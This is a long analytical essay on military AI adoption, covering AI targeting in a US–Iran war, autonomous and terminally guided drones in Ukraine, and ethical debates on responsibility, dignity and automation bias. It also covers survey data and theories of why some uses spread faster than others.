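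The war's worst known targeting error also came on the first day, when a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab, killing 156 civilians, including 120 children. The Pentagon has not released the findings of its investigation. O'Connor reports that US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organisations, and that accounts of the strike attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

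If outdated intelligence was the cause, the software may have worked as designed. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such deaths often resulted from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that copies the existing process can produce the same mistakes faster. He added that armed forces don't get tools that help prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

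People also tend to trust a machine's output too readily, a habit known as automation bias. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* accepts that AI sped up the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, but argues that analysts must still know when to question a recommendation. Feldstein doubts that they can do this in the very little time operators get to review each target.

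Much less is publicly known about the use of AI in the shorter war of June 2025, when Israel and the United States also attacked Iran. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council in November 2026 that both wars had shown AI becoming an instrument of aggression. This accusation comes from one side and does not establish which systems either attacker used in 2025.

### How a drone finishes an attack by itself

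In Ukraine, the most widely used form of AI in weapons runs on a small computer on board a drone. A pilot flies a first-person-view (FPV) drone by watching live video from its camera. The pilot's commands and the video travel by radio, so an enemy can break the connection by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. The connection is also weakest when the drone drops low to attack, because hills or buildings block the signal.

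Terminal guidance allows the drone to complete the attack without a connection. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company whose Lupynis-10-TFL-1 drone flies the last 500 metres by itself. An attack with this kind of drone works as follows:

1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target area by radio, watching the video.
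2. The pilot selects a target on the screen. In the test this was an old car moving along a dirt road, and a red flash showed that the software had locked on.
3. The onboard computer looks for the same object in each new frame of video and works out whether it has moved up, down or sideways in the picture.
4. The computer steers to correct for that movement, and repeats the process until the drone hits the target.
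5. If jamming cuts the radio link after the lock, the drone carries on, because steps 3 and 4 require nothing from the pilot.

At 100 kilometres an hour, the last 500 metres take 18 seconds. The pilot sees and chooses the target less than half a minute before the explosion, but may be unable to call off the attack once the link is lost.

Dozens of Ukrainian military units use the Lupynis drone, according to NPR, but its effectiveness is harder to judge. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that AI could make a user "10,000 times more effective", but he sells the product. The test took place in a field, without explosives, against a car driven by a company employee. It showed that the drone could follow a moving vehicle, but not how often it hits its target under fire.

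Although the pilot approves the target, the choice is also less independent than the five steps suggest. The software has learned from hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects, so it can draw attention to a target before the pilot notices it. In the Radio Svoboda report *Знайшов – уразив* ("Found it, hit it"), a Ukrainian soldier told Vasyl Martyshchenko (Мартищенко) that AI can spot a target from a kilometre away, even when the operator can't see it.

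Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said in September 2026 that drones accounted for over 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). This figure doesn't show in how many of those strikes software chose the target. Other evidence suggests that it did so in almost none. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation into Russia's AI drones, reports that until recently Russia and Ukraine had used machine vision at scale only for terminal guidance.

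### When software chooses the target

Terminal guidance does not help if jamming cuts the link before the pilot has found a target. In those conditions, a drone has to reach the area, recognise a suitable target and attack it without the pilot. The operator chooses the area and the type of target, and the software chooses which specific object to hit.

Choosing a target is harder for the software than tracking one. Tracking only requires matching an object with the same object a fraction of a second earlier, while choosing requires classifying an object the software has not encountered before. When tracking fails, the drone usually misses or drifts onto something nearby, but a recognition failure can send it accurately into the wrong object.

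The human decision also comes much earlier. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 18 minutes to reach a target 30 kilometres away, compared with the 18 seconds of terminal guidance. A bus may have pulled up at the target by then, and if the drone has no radio, nobody can see the bus or stop the attack.

Ukraine believes that Russia used such a drone in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The aircraft was a Molniya, a cheap type of winged drone. Apart from the Nvidia chip, which belongs to a small computer module called the Jetson Orin, and the code listing types of target, Ukrainian investigators have three reasons for thinking that it flew without a pilot:

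- The Molniya drones that they examined had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator.
- The drone that killed the three civilians was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting radio signals.
- A module held pictures of the terrain, which could keep the drone on course.

The missing antennas and the radio silence are strong evidence that no pilot was steering, but they do not prove that the drone chose its target, because a drone could also fly to fixed coordinates without radio contact. The argument for autonomous targeting therefore rests mainly on the code, which Ukrainian experts have described to journalists. According to Meduza, reporters saw and photographed the modules from two of the drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the New York Times article. Tu.no reports that the data came from unexploded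 drones, so the investigators had to infer how the fatal drone worked partly from similar ones.

Outside experts find the Ukrainian account credible. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Before 6 July, Ukraine had also found similar wreckage with a camera and a small computer but no antenna.

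If the account is right, the attack was also a technical failure, because the drone could not get around a building near the petrol station. It killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. An army may have software that recognises a propane tank but no aircraft that can reliably fly to one through a city.

Ukraine says that Russia has been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Fedorov has said that Ukrainian forces are also testing systems that select their own targets in Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014. Meduza reported in August that those tests had caused no known deaths.

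Both countries have some form of this capability and are trying it out in combat, but neither is known to depend on it. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, writes that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, but considers it plausible that hundreds or thousands will be operating within a few years. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

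### Staff work, cyber operations and other machines

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, entered military offices soon after civilian ones. Kreps reports that the Pentagon awarded contracts of up to $200 million to companies including OpenAI and Google. She also describes "shadow" adoption, in which units start using commercial tools without going through official channels, for example to draft intelligence summaries. *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps introduced an official AI tool for operational reports in June 2026, and that it works with Maven. According to the Belfer Center, models can also write scenarios for war games and reduce the number of analysts needed. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China have used a DeepSeek model to generate military simulations.

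There is some evidence that language models have moved closer to the fighting. Iran Herald's *Musks Grok AI helped fire 2,000 missiles at Iran* (2026), a repost of an article by the Russian state outlet RT, describes a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's AI chief on the military importance of Grok, Elon Musk's language model. The US government submitted the declaration in a lawsuit that threatened to restrict the data centres behind Grok, so it had a reason to stress the model's importance. RT also has a reason to sensationalise the American war effort. The article is therefore weak support for the claim in its headline.

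The maturity of AI is hardest to judge in cyber operations. Morgan and colleagues noted that offensive cyber tools cost relatively little to develop and are easy to reuse, and that North Korea and criminal groups had already exploited some of them. These conditions favor rapid adoption, but armed forces reveal little about their methods in this field, partly because a target that knows about a technique can defend against it. AI in cyber operations could therefore be as mature as Maven without the public knowing.

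Uncrewed aircraft that fight alongside piloted ones have matured more slowly. The US Air Force's "loyal wingman" concept would let one person command several of them. The Belfer Center's November 2025 account of the concept is mostly about what such aircraft might do in future operations.

The same was true of swarms, groups of drones that share information and adjust to one another as conditions change. Drones can attack together without forming a swarm. The six or so that flew towards Zaporizhzhia were not transmitting, so they cannot have been coordinating by radio. Kreps reports that AI helped to coordinate FPV drones in Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025. This was an early operational use, but helping people to coordinate drones is a smaller achievement than drones organising themselves.

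Ground robots show a similar gap between use and autonomy. Ukrainian forces already use remote-controlled vehicles to carry supplies, and in September 2026 Fedorov called for a new "Army of Robots". But these vehicles need little AI because soldiers steer them. Armed ground vehicles that can fire without permission, like those in the RAND scenarios, remain far less common than drones with terminal guidance.

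### Why this order?

Five causes might explain why some of these uses matured before others: the data available for training, how much error users will accept, jamming, the cost of each unit, and civilian investment. Some of these explain more than others, but no test can be conclusive because there are few uses to compare and several causes often apply to the same one.

Image recognition came early because there was plenty of data to train it on. The Pentagon already had an enormous supply of drone video when it set up Maven, and the war in Ukraine produces new footage every day. Ground robots are behind partly because video from the air contains little information about whether a vehicle can cross a particular ditch. But the supply of data cannot explain why terminal guidance is in regular use while autonomous target selection is still in trials, since the same footage of tanks and trucks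 can train software for both.

That gap makes more sense given how much error each use can tolerate. When software recommends a target or drafts a report, a person can in principle catch a mistake. With terminal guidance, a person has at least chosen the target. A drone that selects its own target has no such check. The American public seems to draw a similar line. In Morgan and colleagues' survey, respondents found analysing data to locate enemy targets the most acceptable military use of AI, with a score of 4.3 out of 5. Missiles that search for and destroy targets without human authorisation scored 2.2.

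However, tolerance for error is partly a political choice, and it varies between armies and during a war. The Minab strike shows that a force may keep using a system after a disastrous mistake, at least when people still make the final decision. If the Ukrainian account is correct, Russia was willing to test an unreliable targeting system over a city. An army that accepts more civilian deaths can field immature weapons sooner, so the order in which uses mature depends on political choices as well as technology.

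Jamming is a good explanation for why AI advanced furthest in command software in the war with Iran and in the weapons themselves in Ukraine, though it has nothing to do with the rise of Maven, whose users mostly work in headquarters. The United States could process its intelligence far from the fighting and send orders to its forces over links that Iran could not easily cut. In Ukraine both sides jam drones constantly, so a computer on the drone is much more useful. Jamming is probably not the only reason for the difference, because the countries also differ in wealth and in the weapons they have.

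Low unit cost favoured both of the leading uses. The Jetson Orin costs several hundred dollars, so it is practical to put one in a drone that will fly only once. Maven is expensive in total, but its contract ceiling of $1 billion comes to about $10,000 for each of its 100,000 users, and another user adds relatively little to the software's development cost. A combat aircraft costs many millions of dollars, so its owner can't afford to learn by losing hundreds of them. But cost does not explain the slow progress of ground robots, since a simple one can be cheap.

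Civilian investment is the most general of the five causes. Companies had spent heavily on image recognition and text generation before armed forces adopted them. Google helped to build Maven, and Nvidia designed the Jetson for civilian robots and computer vision. Before the war, Azhnyuk's business was Petcube, which sells cameras for watching pets remotely.

The civilian supply chain is also hard to cut off. Nvidia denies selling the modules in Russia, but Ukrainian intelligence found one in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, with markings showing it was made in March 2025, long after Western governments restricted such exports.

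Yet civilian investment is not enough by itself. Companies have spent vast sums on self-driving cars, but autonomous ground vehicles still trail drones in war. Battlefields lack the lanes, signs and detailed maps of ordinary roads, and they have craters, mines and people trying to destroy the vehicle. Civilian technology seems to transfer best when the military task closely resembles the commercial one. For example, finding a truck in military video is much the same problem as finding one in traffic camera footage.

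Of the five causes, jamming is the most likely to change the order next. It made terminal guidance valuable by cutting the link between pilot and drone during the last few hundred metres of an attack. If jammers can break the link several kilometres earlier, before the pilot has seen a target, a drone that needs a person to choose its target becomes useless. Both armies would then have a strong reason to use software that selects targets, even if it made more mistakes than a pilot.

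## Which ethical objections depend on how good the machines become?

If an autonomous weapon never mistook a civilian for a soldier, some objections to it would disappear, others would remain, and a few would become stronger because armies would use the weapon more often. Morgan and colleagues tied the urgency of ethics to the pace of development, but that link holds only for objections that change as the machines improve.

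The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey sorted the objections in a similar way in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019). She separated arguments about what the weapons can do from arguments about what people should let them do, and put their effect on peace in a third group.

### Can a machine tell who is a civilian?

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argued that fully autonomous robots could not comply with the law of war, including the rules of distinction and proportionality. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Noel Sharkey (2012) gave three reasons for doubting that robots could distinguish civilians from combatants. Their sensors could detect a person but reveal little else. Programmers had no definition of a civilian that they could turn into code, because the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian only as someone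 who is not a combatant. Machines also lacked the common sense to interpret a scene, such as insurgents burying their dead.

Uniforms don't identify every legitimate target, because civilians lose their protection when they take a direct part in the fighting. Under the Red Cross guidance described in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012), an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to do enough harm, causes that harm directly, and aims to help one side against the other. A camera may show a man loading a box onto a truck, but whether he is a legitimate target depends on what is in the box, where it is going and why he is loading it.

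Noel Sharkey divided proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim that will do the least incidental damage. US forces already had software for this, called bugsplat. In his example, 200 children are in a school near the target, and the software helps planners find a bomb that would kill 50 of them instead of all 200. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all, given what the attack would achieve.

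The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), compared machines with real soldiers instead of ideal ones. He cited a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians, for example by hitting someone or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17% thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents.

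Arkin reasoned that a robot does not have to protect itself, so its designers can make it hold fire when the target is uncertain. It also has no anger or fear, and it can combine information from more sensors than a person could in the same time. He wrote in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that there might even be a moral duty to use robots if they eventually killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do.

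Noel Sharkey replied that Arkin had not built anything that could do this. Arkin's design relied on an "ethical governor", software that checks a proposed attack against coded rules and blocks any attack that breaks one. The governor needed another system to determine whether the person in view was a combatant, and nobody had developed that system.

Arkin and Sharkey disagreed less about the facts than their conclusions suggest. Arkin thought machines could outperform soldiers in narrow situations, but "not soon and not easily", and he supported a moratorium until they met international standards. Sharkey wanted a ban, but admitted he could not rule out an unexpected breakthrough. Much of their dispute is therefore about how capable the machines will become, and better machines could settle it in Arkin's favour.

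In 2012, Sharkey thought that machines might achieve limited visual discrimination, in tightly constrained circumstances, within fifty years. Fourteen years later, cheap drones in Ukraine recognise tanks and trucks, and language models can describe what the people in a photograph are probably doing. However, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that such systems can fail abruptly in unfamiliar settings. One trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. A weapon that outperforms soldiers in trials could therefore do worse than them in the next war. Armies keep the error rates of their targeting software secret, so outsiders cannot make the comparison that Arkin's case depends on.

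Even perfect recognition would not prove Arkin entirely right. Some causes of civilian deaths he lists are policies, such as punishing a population to make it obey. A robot without anger or fear would carry out that policy more reliably than a reluctant conscript. Arkin knew that armed forces might not want robots that could refuse an order.

Proportionality is also only partly a technical problem. A better machine could predict more accurately how many children an attack would kill. But people do not agree on how many children's lives a destroyed ammunition depot is worth, so nobody could check whether the machine had weighed the lives against the depot correctly.

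### Who answers for a killing that no person chose?

Asaro pointed out that whether a machine can make such decisions well is a separate question from whether it should make them at all. One argument against letting it do so is the accountability gap, which philosophers call the responsibility gap.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined a highly intelligent aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. It has not malfunctioned. It may, for example, have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but Sparrow could not find anyone to charge in the pilot's place:

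- The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. If it learns from experience, they also could not have predicted all its choices.
- The commander sent the aircraft into battle but did not control which people it attacked.
- The machine cannot suffer, so nothing that anyone did to it would count as punishment.

Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to bear responsibility themselves. He argued that a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death, and that it would therefore be wrong to use a weapon that typically makes this impossible.

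The usual reply is that commanders are already responsible for weapons they cannot fully control. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire knows that some shells may miss their target, and is responsible if they do. Sparrow discussed this reply and accepted it for the weapons of 2007. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can also determine who is responsible for autonomous weapons. Reason's *Killer Robots* reports a legal version from the law professor Peter Margulies and others, who argue that because commanders can be liable for unreasonably failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes, the law could also hold them liable for their robots.

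This reply is persuasive for today's weapons. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (2026) recounts a Ukrainian attack near Bakhmut about two years earlier, in which ten small drones flew with no link to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," said Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the drone engineer who described the attack. He said that people who later flew other drones over the area found that the attack had hit a truck and a couple of Russian soldiers. His account is the only evidence for those deaths, but if it is right, whoever launched the drones chose to kill anyone the drones detected there, and would have been answerable if they had killed a farmer.

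Better machines would make the reply less convincing, though the effect depends on how they improve. More reliable machines would cause fewer wrongful deaths. But if commanders are liable only for unreasonable failures, one who trusted a weapon with an excellent record would probably not be liable. The rare wrongful death would then be harder to blame on anyone.

If Sparrow is right, greater independence widens the responsibility gap because the commander controls less of what happens. He allowed that a machine that could suffer as humans do might one day bear responsibility itself. But its destruction would then matter as much as a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of sending a machine.

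A state could close the legal gap by making commanders liable for whatever the weapon does, or by having a senior official accept responsibility in advance. Somebody would then answer for a killing, whether or not they deserved the blame. Sparrow objects that this may punish officers for choices they did not make.

### Is death by machine an affront to dignity?

Asaro holds that no level of performance would entitle a machine to decide to kill. He thinks every use of lethal force requires a human to make an informed and considered decision about the lives at stake, much as a defendant is entitled to have people hear the case. Human Rights Watch objects that autonomous weapons reduce people to data points and cannot understand the value of a life. Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings whose work Amanda Sharkey discusses, adds that the victim has no chance to appeal to the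 attacker's humanity.

But a soldier who dies under artillery fire cannot appeal to anyone's humanity either. In a later article, *Robots and respect*, Sparrow himself argued that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for the enemy. A 2016 response in the same journal, also titled *Robots and Respect*, argued that this supposed difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory. Dieter Birnbacher, another critic Amanda Sharkey discusses, agrees that living in dread of attack can violate civilians' dignity, but missiles and remotely piloted drones can cause the same dread. Sharkey opposes autonomous weapons but concludes that they are not the only weapons that compromise dignity and that campaigners should not rely on the dignity argument alone.

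Defenders of the objection could accept the comparison and condemn more weapons. Sparrow condemns anti-personnel mines because nobody takes responsibility for deciding whom they kill. Taken literally, Asaro's principle would also forbid much ordinary shelling, since gunners who fire at a map reference seldom know who is there. Asaro might answer that a person at least decided to fire at that place and time. But a person also decides to launch an autonomous drone, so the difference is one of degree, and it grows with the time and distance between the decision and the death.

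Greater accuracy barely answers the dignity objection. A weapon that never made a mistake would still not understand what it destroyed, although civilians might dread it less if it behaved predictably. Better weapons could even strengthen one version of the objection. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that systematic killing by machine dehumanises both the people who use the weapons and their targets, and weakens moral restraint. Cheap, dependable weapons would make such killing more routine.

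The hardest case for the dignity objection is a machine that kills fewer civilians than soldiers would. Suppose an attack by soldiers would kill 100 civilians and the same attack by robots would kill 50. Anyone who still prefers the soldiers accepts 50 more deaths because of how the decision to kill is made. Sparrow conceded in *Robots and respect* that confining autonomous weapons to narrow settings could make it much easier for them to identify legitimate targets. But he objected that Arkin's comparison with the average soldier relies on a controversial moral theory that judges actions by their results. People who disagree about that theory could accept the same casualty figures and still disagree about the weapon.

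### Why can a more reliable machine weaken human review?

Armed forces often respond to these objections by keeping a person in the loop. Ukraine's defence ministry, for example, requires someone to verify the target in the final stages of an attack. This requirement protects people only if the reviewer really checks the target.

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, can lead a reviewer to approve a bad recommendation, such as a strike on a clinic that the software has mislabelled as a weapons store. It can also lead a reviewer to overlook something the software did not flag, such as a school next door. Automation bias contributed to the friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot missile batteries in 2003.

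Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop was an illusion, because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. Asaro similarly wrote in 2012 that someone who must approve a stream of targets without enough time or information "may be no better than an automaton". He thought reviewers needed training, good information and time to deliberate, and had to be accountable for their decisions.

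How long people can spend on each target depends partly on staffing. At the rate of about 340 strikes a day in the war with Iran, spending half an hour on each target would have taken 170 hours of work a day, or about 21 people on eight-hour shifts. That is a small team for a large military, but some targets move away in less than half an hour.

Reliability is harder to deal with, because a good record gives people a sensible reason to stop checking. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American nuclear missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to report the warning to his superiors. He decided it was a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles, and partly because he distrusted the system, which he thought the military had rushed into service. He might have believed the warning if the system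 had already run for ten years without a false alarm.

Simple arithmetic shows how an improvement can backfire. If software recommends *n* targets a day, a share *e* of them are wrong, and reviewers catch a share *c* of the errors, the number of wrong strikes is

*n* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

An army cannot judge a targeting system by testing the software alone, because reviewers may become less vigilant as the software improves. If a system generates 340 targets a day with an error rate of 2%, and wary reviewers catch 80% of the errors, about 1.4 wrong strikes a day get through. If engineers halve the error rate to 1%, but the reviewers relax and catch only half of the errors, the number rises to 1.7. In this example, the better software reduces wrong strikes only if reviewers still catch more than 60% of its errors. These rates are invented, and a large enough improvement in the software would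 outweigh any loss of vigilance.

A person reviewing a machine's judgments should not always distrust them, because people also make mistakes. Arkin's example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He suggests that this happened partly because the stressed crew ignored or distorted information that contradicted their expectations. A reviewer therefore has to know when the machine is likely to be wrong, which becomes harder to learn as its errors become rarer.

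### What does the American public object to?

Morgan and colleagues surveyed Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They paid participants $0.71 to rate 26 statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They kept 1,586 of the 2,047 responses, discarding the fastest and slowest tenths and any that looked careless or dishonest.

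Most of the public's concerns about autonomous weapons were not about accuracy. Although 63% of respondents expected the weapons to be more accurate and precise than people, 53% wanted the United States to work with other countries to ban them, so at least 16% held both views. When asked about specific objections, 57% agreed that the weapons are ethically prohibited because nobody can hold them accountable or punish them, and 46% agreed that they are prohibited because they violate the dignity of human life.

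Acceptance varied greatly with the circumstances:

| Use by the US military | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Software that analyses data to locate enemy targets | 87% | 6% |
| Missiles that find and destroy targets without human authorisation | 17% | Almost 70% |
| A swarm of autonomous drones that attacks enemy combatants | 45% | 33% |
| Autonomous weapons, when the enemy is winning without them | 40% | 36% |
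| Autonomous weapons, when the enemy is winning with them | 67% | 13% |

Morgan and colleagues compared the missiles with the two losing battles and concluded that people relax their objections to avoid defeat. That comparison is doubtful because the statement about missiles explicitly described an attack that no human had authorised, and the statements about losing did not. The statement about drone swarms is worded more like those about losing, and it won slightly more support than using autonomous weapons in a losing battle against an enemy without them. The threat of defeat alone may therefore have changed few minds.

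Support rose from 40% to 67% when the enemy was using autonomous weapons, which was the only difference between the two statements about losing. This fits a 2016 survey by Horowitz, which found that Americans were more willing to develop such weapons if they feared that other countries would. If other publics react the same way, one army's decision to use autonomous weapons could remove much of the political resistance to them elsewhere, even if the weapons had not improved.

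The sample was large but not representative. Mechanical Turk workers choose which tasks to do, and 53% of the respondents had a four-year degree, compared with 30% of the population. Hispanic Americans made up 6% of the sample and 18% of the country. Democrats, who were warier of autonomous weapons, were overrepresented, but so were men, who were more accepting of them, so it is unclear which way the results are skewed. The survey also predates the full-scale war in Ukraine, which made attack drones familiar.

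People with military experience supported a ban almost exactly as strongly as others, with average scores of 3.55 and 3.53 out of 5, although Morgan and colleagues write that their support was stronger. People with military experience were more accepting of missiles that attack without authorisation, at 2.7 against 2.1.

### The objections on each trajectory

Human Rights Watch and others argue that leaders will go to war more readily if they can do so without risking their own soldiers. This objection becomes stronger as the weapons improve, because a weapon that often failed would not tempt leaders in this way. In the survey, 53% of respondents thought autonomous weapons would make war more likely.

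Faster progress does not make every objection more urgent. It could solve the recognition problem sooner but weaken human review. An AI winter would slow the spread of new weapons but leave armies with the flawed ones they already have.

| Objection | Effect of better machines | Steady progress | Rapid take-off | AI winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines cannot recognise civilians | Weaker | Eases gradually, if forces wait for good test results | May ease quickly, but forces may skip tests | Remains for weapons already in service |
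| Machines cannot judge proportionality | Partly weaker | Damage estimates improve, but the value judgement remains | The same, with less time for people to judge | Remains largely as it is |
| Nobody is responsible | Fewer wrongful deaths, but blame is harder to assign | States have time to settle liability | Weapons may become more independent before states settle liability | Commanders remain answerable, as for artillery |
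| Machine killing violates dignity | Almost none | Applies to more deaths as use spreads | Applies to many more deaths, sooner | Applies to fewer deaths |
| Human review is too weak | Often stronger | Trust grows as errors become rarer | Reviewers face more targets with less time | Known faults may keep reviewers alert |
| War becomes easier to start | Stronger | Grows as robots replace soldiers | Grows quickly | Grows little |

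## Is steady progress the likeliest path, and does it leave time to think?

Morgan and colleagues thought steady progress the most likely path, although AI was already advancing quickly when they wrote. Military adoption can be steady even when AI advances quickly, because an armed force needs much more than working software before it can rely on a system. It has to buy the system, test it, supply it with secret data, train people to use it and change its procedures to suit. A laboratory breakthrough does little to shorten this work. But the work delays some kinds of military AI more than others, and even gradual change can go further than anyone intended.

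### What slows an armed force down

Procurement accounts for one of the longest delays. Project Maven began almost nine years before the order to make it a program of record. A comparative study of 25 countries, from the United States and China to Estonia and Singapore, found that by early 2024 most forces were fielding AI through experiments and single projects, very few of which became regular programs. This is partly because budgets are designed for hardware. In France, traditional procurement funds research and equipment separately, which suits tanks better than software that engineers continually rewrite.

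Governments also depend on companies they find hard to control. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that strict rules make private experts less useful, while loose ones let them develop the wrong things or sell to rivals. They trace how the United States has moved over several decades from building capacity jointly with companies to regulating them lightly, then to building its own capacity, and then to regulating companies strictly.

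Testing has delayed weapons by years. Kreps notes that laser-guided bombs worked during the Vietnam War, well before US forces used them widely. Long tests, disputes between the services and slow changes in doctrine (the agreed way of fighting) kept them in trials and minor roles. AI is harder to test than a bomb because its failures are so varied. In Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues' *Policy Roundtable*, the engineer Missy Cummings described vision software that recognised a school bus, a scooter and a fire truck in normal positions. When a simulator showed them at odd angles, the software misidentified them as things like a punching bag, a parachute and a bobsled. Vision software has improved a great deal since then, but an enemy still has every reason to expose it to situations that the testers left out.

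Secret data causes delays that are harder to measure, because armed forces rarely publish how long a classified dataset takes to assemble. Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues point out that even allies may refuse to share data for fear of revealing too much. Some data doesn't exist. Software that watches for a nuclear attack has to learn from simulations, but the people who do this job now also have only simulations to learn from, as Horowitz said in a podcast interview, *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (Texas National Security Review, 2026).

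Training for a complicated new way of fighting can take decades. By 2018 the Chinese navy had worked on aircraft carrier operations for 20 years and was only starting to get good at them. The Soviet navy tried for decades to master them and failed.

Trust in AI depends partly on how much people know about it. Horowitz described a study he had published with Lauren Kahn, in which people who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust it, people who knew a little trusted it too much, and people who knew more came closer to the right level of trust. An army that starts out sceptical may therefore become overconfident before it learns when to trust the software.

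None of these barriers is inevitable. Doctrine and training delay deployment only if a military waits for them. In 2024 India deployed Akashteer, an AI-powered air defence network, before it had finished writing the procedures for using it. Kreps thinks the gap between a working technology and its use in combat has shrunk from years to months.

### Why a drone spreads faster than a command system

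Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, proposed adoption-capacity theory as a general explanation of why some military innovations spread quickly and others slowly. To adopt an innovation, a force needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training or operations. According to the theory, the more money or organisational change an innovation requires, the more slowly it spreads.

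Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) adapts the theory to AI. The financial side depends on the unit price and on whether civilians want the technology, because commercial demand helps it spread. The organisational side depends on whether the innovation changes what a force sees as its main task and whether it threatens the force's highest-status members, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

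Aircraft carriers are difficult to adopt both financially and organisationally. Only rich countries can afford large ones, but the Royal Navy, which invented the carrier, was held back by its leaders' commitment to battleships rather than by money. They at first valued carriers almost entirely for launching aircraft that could spot targets for a battleship's guns. The United States and Japan had less invested in battleships and realised that a carrier could be a striking force in its own right.

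An army needs little money or reorganization to adopt a cheap guided drone. The onboard computer is inexpensive and comes from a civilian manufacturer, and a pilot who already flies FPV drones only has to learn how to mark a target on the screen. The unit hunts the same vehicles as before, and no general loses his position. The theory therefore predicts that such drones will spread quickly, to poor armies as well as rich ones.

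An AI-run command system would choose targets across a whole campaign and assign a sensor and a weapon to each. A copy of the software might cost little, but the system needs secure computing and links to equipment of very different ages, much of it belonging to rival services. Horowitz expected even partly autonomous battle management to require new specialists and a promotion system that rewarded people who understood both military operations and the software. An AI-run system could also make large numbers of cheap machines more useful than a few excellent aircraft, which would change the careers that lead to senior command. The theory predicts that forces will adopt such a system slowly and that some will fail to adopt it at all.

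In 2018, Horowitz put Maven among the easy cases because it processed drone video, which threatened no high-status group and did not change how the services worked. He contrasted it with the X-47B, a drone that could take off from an aircraft carrier and land on it by itself. The US military declined to fund the X-47B further, which Horowitz attributes to bureaucratic resistance. By the same logic, Maven would become a harder case if it began to allocate weapons.

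The military uses of AI adopted by early 2024 fit the theory fairly well. In the 25-country comparison, the most common uses of AI in service were in uncrewed systems and surveillance, followed by target detection and data analysis. Almost half the countries used it to forecast maintenance, manage logistics and run training simulations. Fewer countries had fielded AI for command and control than were developing it. Most countries wanted to use AI to do existing jobs better, and none had abandoned the principle of keeping a human in the loop. The comparison sometimes counts a single project as a national priority, so it may overstate how far these countries had got.

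The study also shows that a country's wealth or technical skill can be a poor guide to whether its military has AI. Estonia is a leader in online government, but its military is conservative and has more urgent needs than AI. Other countries acquire AI without developing it by buying foreign weapons that contain it, such as the F-35 fighter. That can be quick, but the buyer may not know exactly what the software does.

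Adoption-capacity theory is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. Horowitz used the age of terrorist groups to measure how readily they could change, but critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a scholarly forum on international security, argued that size was a better measure. Without an agreed measure, a researcher can always explain slow adoption afterward by calling the organization inflexible. War can also lower the barriers to adoption. In 2024, Ukraine decided to create a separate branch for uncrewed systems, which gave drone specialists a career that did not depend on officers from the older branches.

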